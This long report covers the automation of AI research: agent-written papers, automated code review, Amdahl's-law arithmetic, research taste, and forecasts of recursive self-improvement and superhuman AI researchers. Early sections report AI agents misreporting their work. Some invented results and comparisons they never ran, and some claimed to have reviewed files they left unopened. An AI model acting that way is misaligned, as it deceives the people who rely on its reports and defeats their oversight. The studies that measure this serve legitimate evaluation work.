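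A bigger problem with both kinds of review is that reviewers usually judge the manuscript without inspecting the experiments. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. In its test, ResearchArena, three coding agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in all. One automated reviewer read only the manuscripts. Other agents reviewed each paper with its code and logs, and two of the human researchers then inspected everything.

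Judged on the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the average human submission to ICLR in 2025. But the automated reviewer that scored them could barely separate good papers from bad. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. When reviewers could also see the code and logs, average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points for all three agents.

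| Agent and model | Paper does not match code or results | False references | Too few experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Moonshot AI's Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons it had never run. Codex rarely did so, but it often limited its papers to small pilot studies, which made its claims easier to support but less useful. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. Zhang and colleagues reran eight of the topics with Codex on eight faster GPUs, but its average score did not rise, so they blame experimental design rather than a lack of computing power.

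The models in ResearchArena date from early 2026, but reports of bad papers continue. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a December study of 135 papers by nine agents. The researchers found integrity defects in 114 of the papers (84 per cent), and none met all the criteria that scientists had set.

Agents do not always exaggerate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers and had the papers' original authors grade the results. Seven of the 11 people asked had expected the agents to select flattering results, but a review of the agents' code and model calls found no sign of that. The agents began with more marketable claims, then replaced them with negative results, and they supplied a script for reproducing every number. Their papers were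 badly presented, and both were too long for the conference to consider.

The difference from InnovationEval may come from the task. Epoch told its models to beat a baseline, so a negative result counted as failure, whereas a negative result can answer an open question. If so, a laboratory will get more honest reports by asking what an experiment showed than by asking for an improvement. Two projects are too few to establish this, but it would fit what researchers know about reward hacking, which also starts from pressure to raise a score.

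### Code review as a bottleneck

Code is the work that most often needs checking inside a company. At Anthropic, each engineer now merges eight times as much code as before, which has made human review a bottleneck. If reading a day's changes used to take a colleague an hour, reading eight times as much at the same pace would take the whole working day.

Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer to check proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they enter the shared code. When the company tried the reviewer on past changes, it found that reviewing every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs.

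The reviewer is only a partial answer, because about two thirds of those bugs would still have reached users. If bugs per line stayed constant, eight times as much code would contain eight times as many bugs, and catching a third would leave more than five times the original number. Bugs per line may well have changed, since many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own. Any false alarms also take up engineers' time, so the work a reviewer saves depends on more than the share of bugs it catches.

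An automated reviewer may also fail to read everything. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text and compared their final reports with records of what they had done. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four fifths of those, it did not tell the user, and often it claimed to have read everything, so roughly half of all runs ended with a misleading report. In those runs, agents missed deliberately planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they covered every file.

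This failure is easy to catch, because a simple program can compare the files an agent opened with the files it was supposed to read. This check takes no expertise and doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. But it shows only that the agent opened a file, not that the agent understood what is wrong with it.

### Whether checking is scarcer than taste

Deciding which results to trust is part of research taste, but much of the checking described in this section is routine. A program can repeat runs with new seeds, match the compute they use and score a method on hidden data, and a laboratory can prevent the agent from accessing that program.

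Machines are already good at some of this work. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark that Anthropic cites, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and approached the maximum score fifteen months later. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes an automated audit that checks whether agent-written papers agree with their code and outputs, the kind of comparison that Zhang and colleagues made by hand.

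Both models in InnovationEval knew what their reruns would do, so ignorance does not explain the inflated scores either. The laboratory lacked a report it could believe. It could get one by training agents to report honestly or by having an independent system rerun every result they claim. Both approaches might make routine checking plentiful fairly soon, though the independent system would still use GPU-hours.

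Removing the claimed cause is harder to make routine, because someone must first think of other possible causes. In the researcher's first experiment, an agent told to remove the ordering would have shuffled the problems, seen the gain disappear and concluded that starting with easy problems helps. But shuffling also removes the rival cause, recent exposure to hard problems. The value of an ablation depends on which explanations someone has considered beforehand, and thinking of them takes experimental taste.

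Models are also getting better at this kind of checking. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a test in which models had to work with a simulator that left out some real physics. Only GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models succeeded only at their highest reasoning setting, and older models failed. The successful models measured where the simulator was accurate and based their estimates on that, instead of assuming it was right.

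In projects with a clear score, the ability to check results is probably scarcer now than the ability to choose experiments. TasteVal found that the best model chooses experiments at least as efficiently as good researchers do, but InnovationEval shows that a laboratory still cannot accept such a model's account of its results without review. In research without a clear score, people need taste both to choose the next experiment and to decide whether a result is right. A shortage of people with good taste would therefore slow both steps, and hiring more people to rerun code would help little.

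## Why the step left to people limits the pace, with worked numbers

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with 10 spent deciding what to do, 70 building and running experiments, and 20 checking the results. If agents make the building and running ten times faster while a person still does the rest at the old speed, the project takes 37 hours, so the researcher finishes only 2.7 times as fast.

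| Step | Hours before | Share | Hours after | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding | 10 | 10% | 10 | 27% |
| Building and running | 70 | 70% | 7 | 19% |
| Checking | 20 | 20% | 20 | 54% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 37 | 100% |

### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967 for computers that split a job among several processors. If a fraction f of the original time goes to the part that speeds up, and that part becomes s times faster, then

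speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In the project, f is 0.7 and s is 10, so the speedup is 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or 2.7. As s grows, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f), which is 3.3 here. Even if building and running took no time, the project would still take 30 hours. The ceiling is lower when the automated part takes up less of the original time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a step that takes a fifth of the total time. Making that step 20 times faster gives an overall speedup of only 1.235.

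The same arithmetic shows where the next improvement would help most, starting from 37 hours:

| Next improvement | Hours | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building and running become ten times faster again | 30.7 | 3.3x |
| Deciding takes half as long | 32 | 3.1x |
| Checking takes half as long | 27 | 3.7x |

Deciding looks like the least promising target only because the table measures hours and not whether the decision was right. If half of all projects come to nothing, each success takes an average of 74 hours. Suppose spending ten more hours deciding what to work on raised the success rate to three quarters. Each project would take 47 hours instead of 37, but each success would require only about 63.

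### Taking on more work

*Between Spark and Silicon* acknowledges that real projects overlap. The researcher can plan another project while agents spend 7 hours building and running the current one. Her pace then depends on the 30 hours of her own time that each project takes, so she completes 3.3 times as many projects as before, and faster agents would not raise that number.

She could also make each project larger. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with faster machines tend to tackle bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies both ideas to work with AI agents. How much the researcher gains depends on whether her own work grows along with the agents'. The table assumes a project with ten times as much building and running.

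| What else grows tenfold | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 730 | 100 | 7.3x |
| Checking | 910 | 280 | 3.3x |
| Checking and deciding | 1,000 | 370 | 2.7x |

Liang expects human effort to grow in proportion to the size of the task, as in the last row. In Liang's model, a fixed share of the decisions is new to the agent, people have to inspect part of the output, and errors build up until someone corrects them. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but a task twice as large still takes twice as much effort. Liang admits that this follows almost directly from the assumptions, and that it might not hold for an agent that can learn what a person wants during the task.

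If an agent makes a tenth as many errors, people can check its work about a tenth as often. Liang calculates that an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To keep that chance above 80 per cent between checks, someone has to check the work every 22 steps. By the same formula, an agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time needs a check only every 223 steps. This result is more encouraging than Liang's conclusion that checks become rarer only slowly as agents improve.

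For now, human attention seems to be the limit at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents in interactive use were running six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to help them monitor the agents, which saves reading but is also work.

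Adding more agents runs into a similar limit. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of agents and found almost no speedup from adding members when each step depended on the one before. Even when agents could divide the work freely, the speedup stayed well below the ceiling set by Amdahl's law. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the person directing the agents will run out of ideas (*Lossy self-improvement*, Interconnects, March 2026). In his view, three or four agents help a researcher a lot, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day.

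### When extra work can replace judgement

Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs 10 hours of deciding. In practice, a team can sometimes decide less carefully and run more experiments instead, as Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents did. In economics, the elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, the case Amdahl's law assumes, no replacement is possible, and higher values mean easier replacement.

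In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) derives a ceiling on research that includes this possibility. If σ is below 1 and machines can do a share α of the tasks with unlimited labour, research can grow to at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what the same people could do alone. When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's ceiling. The table shows how much the ceiling rises with σ.

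| Share of tasks machines can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 3.3x | 11x | 22x |
| 90% | 10x | 100x | about 370x |

Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, but it comes from a model of automation across the whole economy. Nobody has reliably measured σ for the tasks within AI research, so any claim that human judgement will hold research to three times its old pace, or to twenty, depends on a guess at σ. Both figures are ceilings that research approaches only if AI labour becomes very cheap.

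Economists call tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several growth models in which weak links prevent explosive growth, and one in which it can still happen if automation spreads fast enough. In just 20 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, tasks that only people can do were a tighter limit than the cost of running AI. The share is this low because the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling quickly, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work.

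That estimate is a poor guide to taste because it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person. Choosing the idea for the arithmetic project might take an afternoon, much less time than the coding, but it is the part that people still do. Tadepalli also leaves experimental compute out of the model and counts superhuman research taste only as a gain in efficiency.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be cheapest for a company to give AI a whole run of neighbouring steps, even if people do some of them better. Suppose an agent has to choose between two settings halfway through a job. A researcher would choose better and need only ten minutes, but she would first have to spend an hour reading the agent's work. She should let the agent decide unless her choice would save more than 70 minutes. Small choices in the middle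 of a project are therefore likely to pass to machines early. Choosing the problem is different because it happens before the agents start, so a person has no work to catch up on.

### Taste as a multiplier on computing power

In the 100-hour project, 70 hours go to writing code and waiting for training runs, but agents speed up only the coding. If coding takes 40 of those hours and waiting takes 30, coding ten times faster cuts the project to 64 hours, a speedup of only 1.6x. If better judgement also lets the researcher answer her question with half as many runs, the project takes 49 hours.

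The number of useful results is the number of experiments times the share of them that are useful. Her 400 GPU-hours are enough for ten runs of 40 GPU-hours each. If one run in five teaches her something, she gets two useful results. She would get four if she had twice as many processors, or if two runs in five were useful. TasteVal's compute multiplier measures this kind of trade between judgement and GPU time. The share cannot rise above 100 per cent, so raising it can increase her useful results at most fivefold, but she can go further by designing smaller experiments that answer the same question.

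The same improvement in taste is worth more to someone who directs more computing power. If a GPU-hour costs $2, an improvement that makes experiments 10 per cent more productive is worth $80 to a researcher with 400 GPU-hours and $2 million to one with 10 million GPU-hours.

Taste matters more when code is easy to produce, because agents can then prepare more experiments than the processors can run. Suppose agents have prepared 100 experiments, ten of which would be useful, and a researcher with good taste picks useful ones three times as often as random selection would. Then 30% of the researcher's picks would be useful, rather than 10%.

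| Experiments she can afford | Useful ones found at random | Useful ones found with good taste | Gain from taste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Taste helps a researcher most when she can run many of her candidate experiments but not all of them. If she can run them all, she doesn't need taste to find the useful ones. If she can run almost none, taste improves her odds, but she has few chances to use it.

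A limit on computing power can also make taste valuable while leaving most researchers with little to do, so taste can be scarce without creating many jobs for people who have it. Suppose a laboratory has 50 researchers and enough GPUs for 40 large experiments a month. If each experiment takes four hours to choose and design, one person could plan all 40 in 160 hours, about a working month. The laboratory would want its best judge to do this, perhaps with a few colleagues to challenge the choices. The others could check results or look for ways to make experiments smaller, but any further experiments they proposed would mostly wait for GPUs.

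It is unclear whether judgement can keep replacing computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and research compute from 27 yearly observations of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other. But the largest models also grew, so near-full-size experiments became more expensive. When they counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, σ was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

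Their data are too weak to show which version is right. They assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent.

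Taste could help even if σ is near zero. Whitfill and Wu note that a researcher who can extrapolate accurately from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand of them with the compute that one full-size experiment would need. They treat this ability as fixed, but knowing which small results will hold in a large model is a matter of experimental taste, and AI systems might become better at it than people.

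### What makes a skill more valuable

Automation raises the value of a skill if the skill is needed alongside the work that has become cheap and is still expensive to supply. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study how the value of the remaining work rises. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which shows how one poor part can ruin the whole. In their model, the quality of the finished work is found by multiplying together the quality of each task.

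Suppose a project scores 0.5 for deciding, 0.6 for building and 0.8 for checking, which multiply to 0.24. Raising the deciding score to 0.6 would add 0.048. If agents first raise the building score to 0.9, the same improvement in deciding adds 0.072, which is 50% more. The researcher also has more time for deciding, because she no longer builds. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when machines take over only some of their tasks.

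The gain lasts only until machines can do the remaining task well. A company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow, so once a model has a skill, the price of that skill falls towards the cost of running the model. This may already be happening to experimental taste on problems with quick, clear scores, where the best model in TasteVal did at least as well as experts for about a thirtieth of the cost. Choosing problems is still a better candidate for a scarce skill, because models are not yet good at it and every experiment depends on it.

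The best-known study of how AI affects the value of scientists' judgement is not reliable evidence. A preprint from November 2024, "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", reported that an AI tool at a materials laboratory most helped the scientists who were good at judging its suggestions. MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the author had thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings.

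Some evidence exists, but it is less direct. In *The Remainder Effect*, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) used job advertisements to study what happens after firms automate, and found that employers asked for more of the detailed skills that help determine pay. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly stress autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation, and that junior positions make up a smaller share of technical hiring. Toner and colleagues suggested watching for a similar sign, that a company hires fewer junior engineers because it expects AI to do their work. But the Anthropic findings show what managers at one company believe they need, and those managers could be wrong about how long they will need it.

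### Whether faster research feeds on itself

Amdahl's law applies to one project at a time. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI speeds up research enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no additional people or computing power, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, which makes AI more capable, which in turn adds to research effort. Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on how strongly each link in this loop affects the next.

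In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of research effort has come with about one doubling of efficiency. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 4.5 points. The self-improvement loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which requires an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

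To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of software engineers in early 2025 had not clearly shown any gain from AI, but by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Going from no gain to fourfold over 16 points is compound growth of about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and the acceleration dies out.

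The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be about 4 per cent per point, below both thresholds. They also expect the return to rise as models improve, so a past average is a poor guide to the next model's return.

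Lack of research taste is one of several bottlenecks the paper discusses, alongside shortages of data and of computing power for training, experiments and running agents. The paper leaves a proper model of research taste to future work, but it shows that a version of Amdahl's law applies to the algorithms themselves. If two necessary processes each use half of an AI model's computing power, and AI makes one of them need a hundred times less, the total falls only by about half. Progress would come in spurts, as agents exhaust the improvements they are good at finding and then have to wait for advances elsewhere. Knowing which process to work on next would be a valuable part of problem choice.

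Two METR staff members who co-wrote the paper say in a separate note that the evidence is not overwhelming for any of these bottlenecks, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How much taste progress needs

Anthropic argues that AI research can speed up greatly even if machines never acquire good taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. Anthropic suggests that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5 per cent and machines do everything else instantly, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 20x.

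The 20x ceiling holds only if machines also do the checking. If people still spend 20 of the original 100 hours on checking, the ceiling falls to 4x. Anthropic's argument is a good reply to people who think taste alone will hold research back, but it depends on automating the checking, a problem Anthropic has already run into in its code reviews.

Machines are also far from doing everything else. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own figure, which weights tasks by staff time. If that 26 per cent took no human time and AI had no effect on the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. METR estimates Anthropic's speedup at about 2x, so much of the gain probably comes from work that people still lead and AI makes faster.

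Lambert accepts that AI will automate engineering and much routine research, but he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Agents are good at improving one number at a time, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and a change that helps one can damage another. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He thinks the final bottleneck will be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time experiments take. Even then, company leaders will argue over which projects get the processors.

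Anthropic and Lambert mostly agree about what agents can do now, but they disagree about whether problems will stay easy enough for agents to fix as models become more complicated. A doubled pace of progress at Anthropic shows that the added difficulty has not yet outweighed the help from AI. But Lambert also expected a huge step in 2026, so a better test would be whether the pace keeps rising after agents have made the easy improvements.

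Other sceptics think the main obstacle is data or computing power, rather than taste or complexity. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, a response to Anthropic's report, Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, points to "data and compute bottlenecks". Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar argument that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, including better-filtered text and the costly material used late in training. Companies may be able to gain from better filtering only once, although AI systems could help produce new training material. A shortage of data would weaken the case for taste more than a shortage of computing power would, because good judgement helps researchers get more from a fixed number of GPU-hours but cannot so easily replace examples that nobody has collected.

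## Forecasts of when AI will match human research taste

To predict when AI will do AI research by itself, forecasters have to estimate how quickly it is acquiring research taste. One of the most detailed attempts comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the mathematical model behind its more recent forecasts.

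### Taste as a number

In the model, a researcher's taste is the average value of the experiments she selects. The median researcher at a leading company has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation of skill multiplies taste by about 1.5. Taste then enters a simple product:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

The rate at which a company completes experiments, its throughput, depends on coding labour and experimental compute. Doubling the compute raises throughput by at most 57 per cent, because compute has diminishing returns. Doubling research taste doubles research effort, so it helps more than doubling compute.

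An AI system's taste depends on its effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Each doubling of effective compute raises the system's taste by the same number of human standard deviations, even after it passes the best people. The best people have 3.7 times the median person's taste, so a system three times as many standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median (3.7 cubed), though nobody knows whether ideas that much better exist.

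A company's research taste is the average taste of its researchers after AI has replaced everyone whose taste is worse than the AI's. The table shows this for a hypothetical team of five.

| AI's taste | The team's taste, person by person | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 2.0 | 1.14 |
| 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.3, 2.0 | 1.26 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 for everyone | 2.0 |
| 4.0 | 4.0 for everyone | 4.0 |

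AI with ordinary taste adds little, but once it overtakes the best person, the company gets the full benefit of every further improvement. Averaging people's taste probably undervalues the best researchers, who can set the direction for everyone else. If the person with a taste of 2.0 already chose all the team's experiments, AI would add nothing until it overtook her. The best researchers' taste would then stay valuable for longer but lose its value more suddenly. The forecasters had planned to replace the average with a better measure but ran out of time.

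### The taste-only singularity

Better taste speeds up research, which makes algorithms more efficient. This raises effective compute, which improves taste again. But each improvement in algorithms is harder to find than the last. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, the result is a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before once AI has taken over all the research, even with no extra processors and no better coding. This continues until the process approaches some physical limit.

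If doubling the efficiency of algorithms multiplies taste by 2^m and the difficulty of further progress by 2^β, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. A singularity requires these doublings to get shorter, which happens only if m is greater than β. The median estimates in December 2025 were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. At these values, doubling efficiency raises taste by 19 per cent but makes further progress 24 per cent harder, so each doubling of research speed takes about 20 per cent longer than the last. If taste rose by 35 per cent instead, each doubling would take about 17 per cent less time than the last.

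Because these values are uncertain, the forecasters ran the model many times, varying them each time. With Lifland's estimates, 38 per cent of the simulations produced a taste-only singularity.

### Which inputs are guesses

Some of the inputs come from data, and the forecasters call the rest intuitive guesses. The spread of 3.7 between median and top researchers is an estimate. A survey of 12 people suggested that a standard deviation of skill is worth about as much near the top as in the middle, but the forecasters advise taking it "with a huge grain of salt". They had no record of how fast AI's taste was improving, so they looked at how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures. They are also very unsure how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, with a 90 per cent interval from 2 times to about 200 times.

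In *Takeoff Forecast*, which supplied numbers for *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that an AI system as good as the best researchers, but faster and running in many copies, would make algorithms improve 25 times as fast. They relied most on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations. They guessed that people working without AI would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, with an 80 per cent interval of 1.5 to 10 years. But they gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already have the taste of a top researcher, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines.

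### Putting TasteVal's trend into the model

TasteVal replaces one of these guesses with a measurement. Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026 imply that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 index points since December 2025. Sherburn and Jaffe put that measured rate into the model and ran 10,000 simulations.

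| | Kokotajlo's estimates | With TasteVal's trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index points per doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 (mid-2030) | 2028.9 (late 2028) |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

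The result changes so much because Kokotajlo's estimates were close to the tipping point. If about half of the simulations produce a singularity, m and β are nearly equal in a typical one. Multiplying m by 8/4.6, or 1.74, makes each doubling of research speed take about three quarters as long as the one before. If the first took six months, the second would take four and a half, and any number of further doublings would fit within two years of the start, unless progress reached a limit.

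Sherburn and Jaffe call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They depend on four assumptions:

- The trend since December 2025 continues.
- Taste improves as fast in frontier research as on TasteVal's tasks, which each run on a single processor and give quick, clean scores.
- Problem choice, which TasteVal does not test, improves as fast as experimental taste.
- Kokotajlo's other estimates are right.

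The trend is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. That range includes the 8 points Kokotajlo already used. Before December 2025, each doubling took 15.7 points.

Only the rate of improvement on TasteVal carries over to frontier research. If the level of performance did too, companies would already get better results by letting Opus 5.5 choose their experiments, but people there still judge which ideas and results to pursue. This suggests that TasteVal overstates how good the models are at real research, though companies may also be slow to trust them.

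An error in the estimated level of AI research taste affects the forecast less than an error in its growth rate. For example, withholding the measure of success roughly halved the multipliers of both an older and a newer model. If taste doubles every three months, halving it delays the forecast date by about three months. If taste in real research doubled only every six months, the delay would keep growing.

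Problem choice is the weakest part of the argument. If it counts for as much as experimental taste but does not improve, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points. That is slower than Kokotajlo assumed before TasteVal, so the new evidence should push the forecast later. Problem choice would have to double about every 31 points to leave the original forecast unchanged. Nobody has measured its rate of improvement in comparable units. In the TASTE benchmark, most models were no better than chance at choosing between proposals.

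Sherburn and Jaffe also added their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, which had left out research taste and suggested that AI progress would probably not sustain its own acceleration. Each one-point rise in the taste index makes experimental compute go about 15 per cent further. With this effect included, acceleration sustains itself across most of the range Cunningham and colleagues considered plausible, provided AI directs every experiment and the company spends nothing on human researchers. If people still receive a third of research spending, acceleration sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments account for more than about 30 per cent of spending.

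### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project made its biggest revision on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only an even chance of reaching that point before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

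METR's investigation of Anthropic was their main evidence. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the work and used an index that combines many test results. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and then by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95 per cent interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but other assumptions about how hard the tests are give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

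METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026. The pace without the extra speed is 1 and the extra speed is 0.9, so AI's contribution raises the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues used. If AI caused only half of the extra speed, its contribution would raise the pace to 1.45.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

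| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Keep only the model's simulations that reach 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help to research per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

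The agreement between these methods is limited evidence because they rely heavily on data from one company. The February date is the least reliable. Even with Kokotajlo's estimates, the most aggressive in the group, the model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4 per cent. The date therefore comes from a small and unusual set of simulations, which is the wrong set if METR's estimate is too high. When the forecasters also required the simulations to match a smaller speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

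The group's dates have moved a lot in both directions. *AI 2027* put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in August 2027, but by December 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2031. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update returned the date for the superhuman researcher to 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Yet by METR's estimate, AI was already speeding up research in November as much as it did five months later in the scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, so progress can be behind the scenario on one and ahead on the other.

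People at the AI companies expect similar dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal rather than a forecast, but the company says it reached its previous goal, the research intern, on time. Anthropic's Jack Clark said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2026 that there was a better than 60 per cent chance of a model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028. He imagines telling a system to make a better version of itself and leaving it to do so. A system might manage that by applying known methods more carefully, without matching the best human research taste.

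### Doubts about the dates and the feedback loop

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later grew less comfortable with them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often argue that AI will need data from other fields, which better AI researchers cannot quickly produce. METR's report has no evidence against this view. If the view is right, AI could match human taste in AI research in 2027 while a biologist's taste stayed valuable for many more years.

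Tadepalli's other objection applies directly to AI research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks more compute for experiments probably contributed. If it did, AI explains less of the acceleration, and the figure of 1.7 is too high.

The feedback loop could also be weak even if AI matches the best researchers. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) separately asked eight forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top researchers by 2027.

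Surveys and interviews with AI researchers have tended to produce later dates, but they are poor guides, because researchers who know their work well can still be bad at predicting when machines will learn it. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, so the wording affected the answers more than any evidence the respondents had. The eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 did not expect machines to propose their own hypotheses within five years, but some machines were doing so in about half that time.

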